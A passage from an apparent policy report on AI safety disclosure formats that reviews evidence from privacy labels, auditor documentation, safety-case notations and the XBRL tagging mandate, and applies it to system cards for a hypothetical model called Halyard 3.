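Part of this advantage depends on how the answers are scored. Some of the prose was so vague that "the policy does not say" was a defensible answer, and if that counts as correct, the formats no longer differ significantly on telemarketing. But a form that requires a company to answer yes or no still gives readers information that the prose did not.

The figures for the marketing-list link are also hard to compare, because the standardized format required every company to provide the link and three of the prose policies had none, so readers of the two formats were sometimes answering about different facts. Among the three companies whose prose did include the link, the standardized report raised accuracy from 33% to 85% for one and lowered it for the other two, from 80% to 73% and from 93% to 79%. The large gain was for a 13-page policy with the link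 halfway through a paragraph.

Shorter text isn't the whole explanation. The standardized reports were usually much shorter than the prose policies, but one company's report had 1,843 words and its prose policy had 928. Readers still did better on telemarketing with the report, at 55% against 26%.

A fixed field stops helping when it answers a slightly different question from the reader's, as the question about email addresses shows. The standardized report said that the company might share information with firms whose privacy policies were similar to its own. To find out about marketing emails, readers had to combine that statement with another section, and they did no better than readers of prose.

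Layered notices did worst. Readers were supposed to go on to the full policy when the summary left something out, but few seem to have done so. Their accuracy on telemarketing was worse than chance. Yet they rated their policies easier to understand (4.8 on a seven-point scale) than readers of the other two formats did (4.4 for both). A system card with a short executive summary has much the same layout, and could also leave readers satisfied but uninformed about whatever the summary omits.

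Companies also kept some control over the standardized report. Two companies had the same practices for leaving their marketing lists, yet 79% of readers answered correctly about one and 51% about the other. The first had added a second link in the free text at the end, where people noticed it. Another company wrote that it did not currently support telemarketing, directly above an automatically generated statement that it might use information for telemarketing.

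McDonald and colleagues advised against regulating the format of privacy policies at that stage, given the modest gains. They also noted that each participant had read only one policy. Standardized formats might help more when people compare companies, or once they have learned the layout.

An earlier attempt to turn a whole privacy policy into a grid of icons and colours had not improved comprehension, but a later, simpler label modelled on food packaging gave more encouraging results. Kelley, Cesca, Bresee and Cranor tested it on 764 people recruited through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk and presented the results at a conference in 2010. They compared the full label, a short table and a short standardized text with full policies and layered notices, asking people to find facts and compare companies. People answered faster and more accurately with the standardized versions, and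 enjoyed reading them more.

The grid and the label both had fixed fields. Designers turned the grid into the label by testing versions on readers. Regulators could test a safety form the same way before making it compulsory.

### When the author chooses how hard a report is to read

Researchers chose the formats in all of these experiments, whereas a developer writing a system card can make bad results harder to read than good ones. *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) used a laboratory game to test whether people would do this and whether it would mislead readers.

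A computer gave one player, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 10. The sender had to report it truthfully but could choose how many numbers to split it into, from one to 20. A 3 could appear as "3", or as 20 positive and negative numbers that added up to 3. The other player, the receiver, had 60 seconds to guess the secret number. Receivers earned more when their guess was accurate, and senders earned more when the guess was high. In the main sessions, 294 people played 30 rounds, switched between the roles at random and learned the true number after every round.

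In this game, senders with a 1 or a 2 split the number into at least 15 parts more than 72% of the time, and senders with a 9 or a 10 used five parts or fewer just as often. By the logic of unravelling, complex reports should disappear, because receivers should treat them as a sign of the worst number. Receivers' guesses were off by 0.24 on average when the report was a single number and by 1.28 when it had 20 parts.

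The errors favoured the senders. When the report had at least 15 parts, the secret number averaged 3.7 and receivers guessed 4.2. Yet receivers knew that a complex report suggested a low number. Jin and colleagues asked them afterwards how senders behaved, and the answers implied that receivers should have guessed about 2.5 from the length of the report alone. During the game, they seem to have added up the numbers and trusted the total too much. In a separate arithmetic test, 72.5% of people believed they had got at least three of the four sums right, and 64% had.

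A model with overconfident receivers fitted the receivers' guesses well, but so did a model in which receivers ignored the senders' motives. The working paper favoured overconfidence because of what people had said about the senders. The published version, *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2022), treats both explanations as possible.

Feedback helped less with complicated reports than it does when people withhold information altogether. Receivers overestimated complicated reports less in later rounds but still overestimated them, and their errors on these reports were not significantly different in sessions without feedback. Readers can learn to assume the worst when information is missing, but once they have worked through a complicated table, they have their own answer and may be reluctant to doubt it.

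This is some of the better evidence for fixed fields, because a form that requires the single number "3" stops the sender from splitting it into 20 numbers. But the evidence comes from a simple game. Adding integers against the clock is quite unlike reading a safety argument, and splitting the number never gave the receiver useful information. A long explanation in a system card may be an attempt to bury a bad result, or it may be needed to understand the result, and a rule that banned all complexity would remove both kinds of explanation.

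### What carries over to the public and to auditors

The participants were mostly students and ordinary internet users, reading alone in a single session for course credit or a small reward. Members of the public who open a system card are in a similar position. They have little practice with such documents and can't ask the developer what a sentence means. If anything, the experiments overstate how well these readers would do on their own, since the researchers gave participants the document and asked them to search it. McDonald and colleagues note that few people outside a study even skim a privacy policy.

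Structure could be either less or more useful to auditors than to investors and consumers. Auditors already know what to look for, and similar knowledge may be why tags didn't change how professionals searched in Arnold and colleagues' experiment. In Henderson and colleagues' study, professional background predicted correct ratios about as strongly as the labels did. But auditors also read many reports of the same kind, so they have time to learn a layout, and they often need to compare one model with the next, which most of these experiments didn't test.

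The participants' task also differed from an auditor's. They had to find or calculate something from documents that the researchers had supplied as true, while an auditor has to ask whether the developer ran the right test and whether the reported score is real. An auditor can also request the underlying records when an entry looks odd. None of the experiments measured how format affects readers' suspicion about what a document reports.

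Investors and auditors also have different reasons to read carefully. In *Coordinated Inattention and Disclosure Complexity*, Qu, Williams and colleagues (2024) studied a game that rewards players for matching one another's choices. Players who could understand a disclosure were less likely to analyse it, especially when they thought that others wouldn't understand it. An investor may behave like this because she makes money partly by predicting what other investors will believe. An auditor doesn't have this reason to skip a difficult chapter, though she may have another if her client would prefer that she didn't read it.

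## Experiments with auditors, doctors and safety reviewers

Before financial auditors decide how far to trust a company's figures, they look at its internal controls, the routines that prevent theft and mistakes. One such control is a rule that whoever approves a payment may not also send it. Auditors have to record what they find, and some write a narrative while others fill in a questionnaire or draw a flowchart of how each transaction moves through the company. All of them are looking for weak controls, so researchers can compare the formats by counting the weaknesses each group finds.

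### Questionnaires and flowcharts

Bierstaker and Thibodeau (2006), in *The effect of format and experience on internal control evaluation*, ran a field experiment with 73 auditors. Those who completed a questionnaire found more of the weaknesses in the design of the controls than those who wrote a narrative, although the effect varied with their experience of evaluating controls. Bierstaker and Thibodeau think the questions reminded auditors of things they already knew. They also noted that practitioners and standard setters seemed to be moving away from standard questionnaires, and thought auditors could lose something as a result.

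The results for flowcharts are mixed. Bierstaker and Brody (2001) found that using flowcharts instead of narratives didn't affect auditors' performance. In a later experiment, auditors who drew flowcharts themselves understood the client's transactions and evaluated the controls better than auditors who wrote narratives.

Much of the benefit may come from the work of filling in the form. *Auditors' memory of internal control information* compared audit seniors who completed a control questionnaire with seniors who reviewed one that someone else had completed. The seniors who completed one retained significantly more information about the controls. The study drew on a psychological theory that people remember information better when they have to think harder about it.

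With AI safety forms, the person who does this thinking usually works for the developer. An engineer who reaches the box for "Uncertainty" may realize that nobody has calculated a margin of error, and then calculate one. An auditor who reads the finished form sees only the answer. She might learn more by filling in a blank copy from the test records and comparing it with the developer's version, but she would need access to those records and much more time.

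*Do Client-Prepared Internal Control Documentation and Business Process Flowcharts Help or Hinder* (Bierstaker, Hunton and Thibodeau, 2009) reports a larger experiment, with 395 auditors, but it is too uncertain to use as evidence. Bentley University investigated James Hunton and concluded in 2014 that he had fabricated data in two other papers. The American Accounting Association then retracted 25 more articles, according to Retraction Watch's *Accounting professor notches 30 (!) retractions after misconduct finding* (2015), partly because his co-authors couldn't produce the data or confirm that the studies had taken place as described. The association found no evidence that the co-authors had known about the misconduct.

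### When a longer form makes a client look safer

Auditors may find more weaknesses in total with a questionnaire even if it stops them from looking beyond its questions. For example, a client might have 15 weaknesses, ten of which the questionnaire asks about. An auditor using the questionnaire finds eight of those ten and one of the other five. An auditor writing a narrative finds five of the ten and three of the other five. The first auditor finds nine weaknesses and the second finds eight, but the first misses four of the five that the questionnaire leaves out. With a new kind of AI model, the weaknesses the questionnaire leaves out might be the ones that matter most.

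A different problem can arise even when the form covers everything. In *The Effect of Fraud Assessment Documentation Structure on Auditors' Ability to Identify Control Weaknesses*, Agoglia, Beaudoin and Tsakumis tested three ways of organizing a written assessment. They gave 108 practising auditors from large international firms a case based on a real company where someone had stolen assets. The case file contained 126 pieces of evidence about the company's controls.

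Half the auditors, with an average of four years' experience, prepared the assessment. Agoglia and colleagues randomly assigned each of them to one of three formats:

- **Supporting documentation** asked for evidence that backed up the auditor's own conclusion.
- **Balanced documentation** asked for important evidence on both sides.
- **Component documentation** asked for evidence on both sides for each component of the control environment, so it was the most itemized of the three.

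The preparers then rated ten possible problem areas from 1 (highly likely to be a problem) to 10 (highly unlikely). Two people who had worked on the real audit had identified four of the ten as serious weaknesses, and three audit partners had confirmed this. The four included management's attitude to overriding controls and the way the company divided duties among staff in key jobs.

The other 54 auditors, who averaged 8.7 years' experience, acted as reviewers. Each saw the same case file and one preparer's assessment and ratings, then gave their own ratings. The table shows each format's average ratings for the four real weaknesses, so a high rating means that the auditor was too relaxed.

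| Format | Evidence items recorded | Favourable items | Preparers' rating | Reviewers' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 21.0 | 7.9 | 3.89 | 4.04 |
| Balanced | 27.9 | 14.6 | 3.94 | 3.92 |
| Component | 51.9 | 33.4 | 5.61 | 4.60 |

Preparers with the component format were clearly less worried about the weaknesses than the other two groups. Their ratings differed from the audit partners' by an average of 2.9 points, compared with 1.6 or 1.7 for the others. The format made no significant difference on the six areas where the company was strong, so the other two groups weren't just more pessimistic about everything.

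The component group recorded more problems than the other groups but worried about them less. Subtracting the favourable items from the total leaves about 18 unfavourable ones, compared with about 13 in each of the other groups. Drawing on work by Karen Pincus (1989), Agoglia and colleagues argue that each item counts for less when there are more of them. Even a troubled company does most things properly, so an auditor who has to write about every component records many reassuring items.

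A safety form with a section for every category of risk could have the same effect. If a model is dangerous in one category and harmless in 19, the form will contain 19 reassuring sections, and the developer's staff will have written all of them before they decide how worried to be. The results for the balanced format suggest that asking for evidence on both sides does no harm in itself. The harm seems to come from making the author provide it many times, although the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the number of sections from that of the amount of evidence people put in them.

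All three formats were written assessments, so the experiment did not compare forms with free prose. But its result is a reason not to assume that more fields are always better. An earlier experiment, which Agoglia published with two other colleagues in 2003, found much the same for auditors' overall judgement of a client. The component format produced the most evidence and the lowest assessments of fraud risk.

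### What reviewers can correct

The reviewers are the experiment's closest match to an outside auditor reading a developer's report. On average they undid much of the damage, and the remaining differences between the formats were not statistically significant. The correction came mainly from the more experienced reviewers. When Agoglia and colleagues split the reviewers of component documentation at the median level of experience, the less experienced half gave the weaknesses an average rating of 5.03 and the more experienced half 3.79. Each half had only about nine people, and the reviewers had assessed their own experience, but a regression using all 54 reviewers supported the same pattern.

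Agoglia and colleagues expected less experienced reviewers to start from the preparer's rating and adjust it too little. They expected experienced reviewers to know which facts to look for and to disagree more readily. If a regulator gives a long form to junior staff, they may therefore approve it without catching its errors. Experienced staff would do better, but the regulator may not be able to find them.

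The reviewers also had the whole case file, so they could see what the preparer had played down, unlike someone who reads only a published system card or a completed form. Access to the underlying evidence may matter more than the format of the report, but the experiment didn't test this because every reviewer had the same access.

### Fuller medical reports and better-understood ones

After removing a tumour, a surgeon relies on the pathologist's report to learn how large it was and whether cancer cells reach the edge of the removed tissue. A busy pathologist writing in free text can forget to mention the edge, and a template with a required field makes this less likely. The template makes reports more complete, but this doesn't show that surgeons understand them better.

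In an invented example, 100 surgeons each receive one report. When the reports are written in prose, 80 mention the edge and 95% of their readers understand the statement correctly, so 76 surgeons know the answer. With a template, 98 reports mention the edge, but in a terse code that only 85% of readers understand correctly, so about 83 surgeons know the answer. The template therefore adds 18 reports that mention the edge but only seven surgeons who know the answer. If a harder code reduced correct readings to 75%, about 74 surgeons would know the answer, slightly fewer than with prose.

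Counting completed fields would show the same large improvement in both cases. Such a study is easier to run because it doesn't need surgeons, but it can't detect false entries. A radiologist who thinks a shadow on a scan is probably an old scar may have to choose between "normal" and "abnormal", and either answer leaves out the doubt that a sentence would have expressed. Counts of completed fields in AI documentation have the same limits.

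### Drawing the argument

The Halyard 3 record left out the admission that written questions don't measure hands-on skill. A comment box could include that admission, but wouldn't show which conclusion it weakens. Engineers in safety-critical industries have developed formats that show this connection.

These engineers often have to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They originally wrote safety cases in free text. According to *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019), the main difficulty was making sure everyone involved understood the argument the same way.

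The most widely used alternative is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which represents the argument as a diagram of linked boxes. Each claim is a "goal". A "strategy" explains how smaller goals together support a larger one, and a "solution" points to a piece of evidence. Other boxes hold context, assumptions and "justifications", which are the reasons for a choice. Some links show that one element supports another, and others attach background information. An author can mark a goal as "undeveloped" if its argument is unfinished. *ACCESS* (2024) describes these elements and adds that engineers can group them into modules and reuse the argument for one component in a different system.

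Part of the Halyard argument would look like this in GSN, with the boxes set out as rows:

| Element | Content | Attached to |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | Halyard 3 gives no serious help to someone building a biological weapon | top of the diagram |
| Context | public release, with safeguards on | Goal 1 |
| Strategy | show that the model lacks the skill and that safeguards would block its use | Goal 1 |
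| Goal 2 | the model's laboratory knowledge is below the danger threshold | Strategy |
| Solution | 61% on 120 questions, against a threshold of 65% | Goal 2 |
| Assumption | written questions are a fair guide to hands-on skill | Goal 2 |
| Goal 3 (undeveloped) | safeguards block harmful requests | Strategy |

The admission about written questions now appears as an assumption that Goal 2 depends on. A reviewer who rejects the assumption can see that only Goal 3 is left to support the main claim, and that the developer hasn't yet offered evidence for Goal 3. Neither the paragraph nor the flat record made this clear.

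The diagram doesn't show whether the evidence is good enough. A line from the test result to Goal 2 means only that the author thinks the result supports the goal. Halyard's score is too close to the threshold to establish whether Goal 2 is met, but the line would look the same if the model had scored 20%.

### Who finds the diagrams useful

*Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* reports that better comprehension is the main benefit for organizations that adopt GSN. This claim is based on companies' experience, and the companies that adopt a notation may be the ones it suits.

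Practitioners' views are more mixed. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports interviews with 19 people who work with assurance cases, a broader category that includes safety cases. Seventeen had used a structured notation, 13 had used narrative reports, and 11 had used both. Many liked the notations for helping them and their colleagues organize information. Four had negative opinions, and one of these four complained that the notation adds unnecessary things such as contexts and packages, when "arguments are about premises and reasonings".

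That objection is serious for a regulator considering whether to ask AI companies for GSN diagrams, because reviewers have limited time and would spend some of it checking whether the developer had used the right kind of box. The praise also comes largely from people describing how they organize their own work. As with the auditors' questionnaires, a format that helps an author think may not help somebody else read the result.

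To test whether structure helps reviewers even without a diagram, researchers could give different reviewers the same flawed argument as plain prose, structured prose or a diagram. *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation* (2023) describes structured prose as text that sets out the same elements and relationships as a GSN diagram and that software or a person can turn into one. If reviewers found the flaw equally often with structured prose and the diagram, and more often than with plain prose, the benefit would come from spelling out the links, not from drawing them.

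### The Nimrod and the problem of arguing for safety

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. The people responsible had assumed that an aircraft with such a long service record must be safe, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

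Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases themselves encourage confirmation bias, because people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. She proposed that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

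Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and understandable, and he proposed calling them "risk cases" to keep attention on what might go wrong. Defenders of the method can also point out that an engineer who is convinced her product is safe will be just as biased when she writes an ordinary report. In a GSN diagram, she at least has to attach her assumptions to the claims that rely on them, and a reviewer can go through them one by one.

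This defence works for weaknesses that the author has put in the diagram. If she never thought of a fire near the fuel pipes, or thought of it and left it out, the diagram has no empty branch to show the omission. Some notations try to deal with this by building the argument around doubts. In Eliminative Argumentation, which *LLMs as Judges* (2025) lists alongside GSN, the author writes down reasons why a claim might be false and then tries to rule them out. The list can still be incomplete, but a reviewer who thinks of another doubt has an obvious place to add it.

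Agoglia and colleagues' experiment slightly complicates Leveson's criticism. Auditors using the supporting format, which asked only for evidence that backed their conclusion and so might encourage confirmation bias, judged the weaknesses about as well as those who had to give both sides. However, they could choose which conclusion to support, and more than half the evidence they recorded was unfavourable to the client. Someone writing a safety case starts with the conclusion that the system is safe. Researchers could test how much this matters by giving reviewers the same evidence under two different headings, one saying that the model is safe to release and the other that it isn't, and comparing how many flaws they find.

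## What happened in financial markets when tagged filings became mandatory

The experiments with investors, consumers and auditors mostly measured how people read or fill in a document. In a real market, the companies writing the documents can also react, for example by publishing more once they expect closer reading. The American XBRL mandate let researchers study how both readers and companies responded, across thousands of companies over several years.

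### The same duties in a new format

In April 2009, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required public companies to file a tagged version of their quarterly and annual accounts along with the ordinary text. It phased the requirement in by public float, roughly the market value of the shares that outsiders can trade. Blankespoor (2012), in *The Impact of Investor Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice*, gives the timetable:

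| Companies | First tagged accounts, for periods ending from | Separate tags for every footnote number from |
|---|---|---|
| Float over $5 billion | 15 June 2009 | June 2010 |
| Other companies with a float over $700 million | 15 June 2010 | June 2011 |
| All others | 15 June 2011 | June 2012 |

In its first year under the mandate, a company tagged each number in the main financial statements but put only one tag on each footnote. Software could then find the footnote on debt, for example, but a reader still had to pick out the interest rates. From the second year, the company had to tag every number in the footnotes too.

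The mandate didn't require companies to disclose new information, which makes it a natural experiment, an event that changes one thing for some companies and not others without a researcher arranging it. Without such an event, it is hard to tell whether the effort of reading reports affects how much companies disclose, because longer reports also take more effort to read.

Most of the studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in companies that had to start tagging with the change over the same period in companies that didn't. If both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the gap between the two changes is the effect of tagging.

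Suppose the first group goes from 1,700 footnote numbers to 1,850 and the second from 1,000 to 1,025. The estimated effect of tagging is the first group's increase of 150 minus the second group's increase of 25, or 125 more footnote numbers.

The estimate is wrong if something else affected the two groups differently. That is a real worry because the SEC made the largest companies tag their filings first, and a recession or a new accounting rule could easily affect large companies more than small ones. In Blankespoor's data, the first adopters had an average float of $18.9 billion, compared with $1 billion for the rest.

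### Companies published more numbers

Blankespoor expected companies to put more numbers in their footnotes once software could extract them. More readers would increase both the benefit to a company of a detailed footnote and the harm from a sparse one. Tags also make it easier to compare competitors' footnotes and see which company has left something out. Pressure from such comparisons had sometimes worked even without tags. When General Electric expanded its footnotes in 2002, analysts challenged other companies to do the same.

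Companies could instead have cut their footnotes to avoid attention or save money on tagging. Blankespoor thought saving money was an unlikely motive, because setting up a tagging system costs much more than adding another tag.

Blankespoor (2019), *The Impact of Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice*, reports that companies disclosed more numbers in their footnotes when detailed tagging began. The result held when she compared adopters with matched companies that hadn't yet adopted, and when she used two other strategies to separate the effect of tagging from other causes. She also looked at which types of footnote grew, and concluded that companies were probably responding to regulators as well as to other readers.

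Her 2012 draft shows the rough size of the effect, although it compared companies that adopted detailed tagging with all other companies instead of matched ones. She wrote a program to count the numbers in the footnotes of 13,969 annual reports from 2006 to 2010, 323 of which had detailed tags. Because she used the same program throughout, she could compare reports from before and after tagging. Adopters published about 135 more numbers than before, or 7% of their average of 1,825. The table shows how much more they added than companies that hadn't adopted tagging.

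| Adopters | Extra footnote numbers, compared with non-adopters |
|---|---|
| All | about 125 |
| All, after allowing for mentions of derivatives and financial instruments | about 112 |
| Complicated companies | about 160 |
| Simpler companies | about 80 |
| Companies with more analysts or institutional shareholders | about 90 |
| Companies with fewer of them | about 180 |

The second row deals with a weakness in the natural experiment. The mandate added no duty to disclose, but new accounting rules on financial instruments and derivatives took effect in 2008 and 2009 and could also have affected disclosure. Controlling for how often each report mentioned these subjects lowered the estimate only slightly. Excluding zeros, which companies sometimes use to fill blank cells and make tagging easier, also changed little. When Blankespoor repeated the analysis as if the mandate had started in 2008,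 she found no effect, as expected if the mandate caused the change.

The differences between companies also fit her explanation. Complicated companies, such as those in several industries, had more details worth finding. Companies that many analysts already followed had less reason to expect new scrutiny.

The evidence is weaker when the companies compared are closer in size. When Blankespoor compared only the smaller half of the adopters with the larger half of the other companies, disclosure still rose, but the difference between companies with more and fewer institutional shareholders disappeared. The adopters in this comparison were still, on average, more than three times as large as the other companies.

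Footnote disclosure went up, which is encouraging for AI. In the theory of Hirshleifer and colleagues, a format that makes published results easier to see can discourage disclosure if readers still don't notice what is missing. The increase is what one would expect if tags also made gaps easier to notice. But a count of numbers is a weak measure of quality, as Blankespoor acknowledges, and some of the extra numbers may have given readers more to sift through.

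The mandate may also have made companies' writing worse. *Reporting Technologies and Textual Readability*, another difference-in-differences study, found that the first adopters' ordinary annual reports became harder to read after the mandate. The effect was concentrated among groups such as smaller adopters and those with more numbers in their reports. A regulator that introduces a safety form should therefore check whether the accompanying explanation gets worse, especially if it relies on that explanation to understand the limits of each test.

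### Who gained from the tags

The SEC hoped that tagging would help small investors catch up with large ones, but the earliest evidence suggests the opposite. Blankespoor, Miller and White (2014) studied trading around annual reports in the first year of the mandate. They looked at the bid-ask spread, the gap between the price at which a dealer will buy a share and the higher price at which she will sell it. Dealers widen the gap when they fear that the other trader knows more than they do.

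Bid-ask spreads widened for companies that had started tagging, compared with similar companies that hadn't. Trading also fell, particularly in small trades. Both changes would be expected if traders thought well-equipped investors were getting more out of the tags than everyone else. Few people seem to have had the tools to use them. In a 2012 Columbia University survey of 26 analysts and investors, about two (8%) used XBRL data in their work.

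The two results are compatible because companies can publish more while the best-equipped readers gain the most from it. The results also come from different stages of the mandate, and in the first year companies still tagged each footnote as a single block. The early study counts against the claim that tagging automatically helps the public, although it reported signs that the effect was fading.

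Bhattacharya, Cho and Kim (2018), in *Leveling the playing field between large and small institutions*, studied professional investors instead, using a database of 982 institutions. After companies began tagging, small institutions increased their trading around annual reports more than large ones did, and responded faster. Their share picking in that period also improved relative to that of large institutions. The gains tended to be greater when the reports were complex. To check that something else wasn't responsible, Bhattacharya and colleagues repeated the tests around earnings announcements, where tagging shouldn't have mattered.

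Their explanation is that a reader needs some financial and technical skill to use the tags. Large institutions had that skill but had less to gain, because some had already built their own systems. Morgan Stanley's ModelWare, for example, turned company accounts into data its analysts could compare. Small institutions could use the tags and had no such system. Individuals often lacked the skill or the software.

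If AI safety records work the same way, the first to benefit may be small research groups and specialist journalists who can write a script but don't have time to copy figures out of every system card. A large government institute with its own database would gain less. Most of the public would gain only if one of these groups turned the records into something readable.

Tags also seem to have made share prices reflect the accounts more fully. Hirshleifer and Ma (2024), in *The Effect of New Information Technologies on Asset Pricing Anomalies*, studied patterns in which a company's accounts predict its later share returns. For example, companies that expand their assets quickly tend to have lower returns afterwards. If investors had fully used the accounts, share prices would already have reflected this.

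They compared XBRL with EDGAR, the SEC's electronic filing system, which put company reports online in the 1990s. Before then, investors had to visit an SEC reading room in Chicago, New York or Washington, or pay a data supplier. EDGAR made the reports easier to obtain, and XBRL made it easier to extract the numbers from them.

XBRL weakened five accounting patterns, taken together, by an estimated 0.45% a month, and EDGAR weakened them by an estimated 0.39%. Neither had a reliable effect on three patterns based on share prices and share issues, which investors could follow without reading the accounts. This contrast makes it less likely that the accounting patterns faded for an unrelated reason. However, when Hirshleifer and Ma tested the five patterns separately, the XBRL effect was statistically significant for only two, and their working paper had not been peer reviewed.

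The tags later became easier to use. Companies had filed a tagged copy separate from the report that people read. In 2018 the SEC began moving them to Inline XBRL, which puts the tags inside the readable document. According to *Initial Evidence on the Market Impact of the iXBRL Adoption*, the American Accounting Association's summary of a study of the change, spreads narrowed and share prices reflected the news in annual reports faster. The drift in prices over the 90 days after a report shrank by 3.5% to 5%.

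Spreads widened when companies first had to tag their filings and narrowed when they moved to inline tagging. The second study compared two kinds of tagging, so it doesn't show that the original mandate eventually helped small investors. Its result is still a reason to put the tags of an AI safety record in the system card itself, where a reader can see a number and its explanation together.

SEC staff conclude in the *Semi-Annual Report to Congress Regarding Public and Internal Use of Machine-Readable Data* (2026) that tagging has lowered processing costs and made share prices more informative, though they cite the 2014 study as a contrary finding. The SEC has promoted XBRL for many years, so its staff aren't neutral judges, but the studies they cite come from many different researchers.

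### Effects on investment and tax

Tagging may also have changed how companies behaved. *Information Processing Costs and Firms’ Investment Efficiency* (2022) examined investment efficiency, which is lower when a company spends on poor projects or passes up good ones. Outsiders who can read the company's accounts more easily may notice either mistake and press managers to correct it.

The study found that standard tags improved investment efficiency, while tags that companies created themselves hindered it. Companies also hired more efficiently after the mandate, and their return on assets rose. Investment efficiency improved less for clients of the four largest audit firms, perhaps because outsiders already trusted those companies' accounts.

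The contrast between the two kinds of tag matters for AI disclosure because it suggests that machine-readability is not enough. Software can read both kinds, but companies' own tags did not help. The tags may not be the cause, though, because a company that needs many of its own may have an unusual business, which may be harder to run efficiently.

The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Information Processing Costs and Corporate Tax Aggressiveness* describes a study of small companies by Jeff Chen and three colleagues. They found that companies became significantly less aggressive in avoiding tax after they started tagging their filings. They argue that tagging made excessive tax avoidance easier for investors and regulators to spot, so managers were more likely to get caught. The effect was stronger in companies with weak outside monitoring.

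This is the most hopeful finding for a safety regulator, who presumably wants developers to make safer models and not just publish tidier reports. But the effect depends on someone being able to act on the data. A tax authority can demand payment, whereas a reader who finds a weak safeguard in a safety record may have no power to make the developer fix it.

The mandate also met the most political resistance over small companies. In February 2016 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give a five-year exemption to companies with annual revenue below $250 million, roughly 60% of American public companies. Supporters argued that tagging cost small companies more than it was worth. Opponents replied that these companies had already learned how to do it and could find it harder to raise money if they stopped.

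### Custom tags and errors

A company can create its own tag, known as a custom tag or an extension, when the official list has none for the item it wants to report. The SEC allows this because some companies have unusual circumstances, according to its *Trend Analysis on Custom Tag Rates in XBRL Exhibits*. Without custom tags, a company with an unusual item would have to leave it out or report it under a tag whose definition doesn't fit.

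Software can tell from a custom tag which company reported an item, but not which items at other companies match it. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite research that found 40% of the custom tags in filings from the first year or so of the mandate were unnecessary, because the official list already had an equivalent. That list had more than 15,000 entries, so the preparers may not have found the right one.

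Companies have kept using custom tags even as they have gained experience with tagging. XBRL US (2020), an industry body, reported that the custom-tag rate fell from 18% to 17%. XBRL US (2025) reported a fall from 18% in 2023 to 17% in 2024, so the rate was no lower than several years earlier. The larger companies, which were among the first to start tagging, had a rate of 16%.

These rates limit comparison more than they seem to. If each of five companies independently has an 83% chance of using the standard tag for an item, software can match that item between any two of them 69% of the time, but across all five only 39% of the time. In practice, custom tags will be rare for common items such as revenue and frequent for unusual ones, so software will be much worse at matching the unusual items. In AI safety, unusual items such as a new kind of dangerous behaviour may be what an auditor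 most wants to compare.

*Excessive custom XBRL tag usage in 10-K filings and SEC oversight* (2025) concludes that excessive use of custom tags reflects weaknesses in a company's disclosure, and that the SEC's review process reduces those weaknesses. This suggests that a regulator should let AI developers add their own fields but have staff ask why an existing field wouldn't do. Staff could also add a new standard field when several developers report the same thing in custom fields.

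Tagged filings also contained plain mistakes. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite a comparison of all tagged filings up to September 2009 with the companies' published accounts. It found errors in about 25% of the filings, with an average of seven errors per filing. A 2010 count found errors in only about 1% of tags, most of them easy to correct. These figures can both be right because one filing contains hundreds of tags.

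Companies make mundane types of mistakes when they tag filings. The SEC's *Office of Data Standards and Innovation Staff Observations, Guidance, and Trends* lists guidance on negative values, scaling and dates. In a scaling error, a company that reports in thousands of dollars might tag revenue of 5,000 as $5,000 when it means $5 million. A person reading the accounts would see "in thousands" at the top of the page, but a program that ranks companies by revenue would use the tagged figure and rank the company too low.

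Bhattacharya and colleagues think the data have probably become more reliable since the early years, but errors persist. A recent list of notices from SEC staff includes one on mistakes in tagging public float and another on incomplete tagging by business development companies, a type of investment fund. Neither title gives an error rate. The custom-tag figures don't measure errors either, because a filer can use a custom tag correctly or put the wrong number in a standard one.

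Software can easily catch many of these errors by comparing this year's revenue with last year's or checking that a total equals the sum of its parts. It could run some similar checks on an AI safety record, such as confirming that a score of 73 out of 120 is reported as 61%. But these arithmetic checks wouldn't detect that a developer had tagged a test as "safeguards off" when the safeguards were on.

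### Earnings news that investors ignored

After the mandate, people looked up more company information. One estimate is a rise of 49% among less sophisticated traders and 26% among more sophisticated ones. But they may not have used what they found. *Why Do Individual Investors Disregard Accounting Information?* (Blankespoor, deHaan and colleagues, 2019) tested whether individuals use accounting news when it takes almost no effort to find.

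One study examined automated news articles that reported a company's latest earnings together with its past share returns. Investors who read them didn't have to know that the company had filed a report, or search it for the earnings figure. If learning of the report and finding the figure were the main obstacles, these investors' trades should have reflected the earnings news.

The researchers found no evidence that people traded on the earnings information in the articles. Individuals' trades responded instead to the past share returns in the same articles, which suggests that people read the articles and acted on part of them. They may have found it easier to see that a share had gone up than to work out what the earnings meant for its value, or they may have cared more about the share price to begin with.

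Individuals could still benefit from accounting information if an adviser or a fund manager used it for them, but the result suggests that making a figure prominent isn't enough. A public summary of an AI model's safety might give its rank on a popular benchmark next to the result of a test for biological risk, and readers could notice the rank but ignore the test result. A plain sentence explaining what that result means for them might help more than another tag.

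### Accounts have agreed units

Company accounts had several advantages before anyone tagged them. The figures were in dollars, and accounting standards already defined revenue and debt. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes those standards, also maintains the dictionary of XBRL tags, so a tag can refer to a definition that accountants already use. Auditors already checked the accounts, and banks and funds paid analysts to read them.

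AI safety tests lack most of this, so it would be even easier to compare safety scores that aren't comparable, as retail investors did with tagged ratios in the laboratory.

Some fields in the Halyard 3 record, such as the model version, the evaluator and the safeguards, are ready for standard tags now. An auditor needs all of them to compare two scores, although they don't measure how dangerous the model is. A tag for the level of biological risk should probably wait until developers and regulators agree on how to measure it. Until then, a developer could tag the name of its test and its own threshold, so readers could at least see when two companies had used different tests or thresholds.

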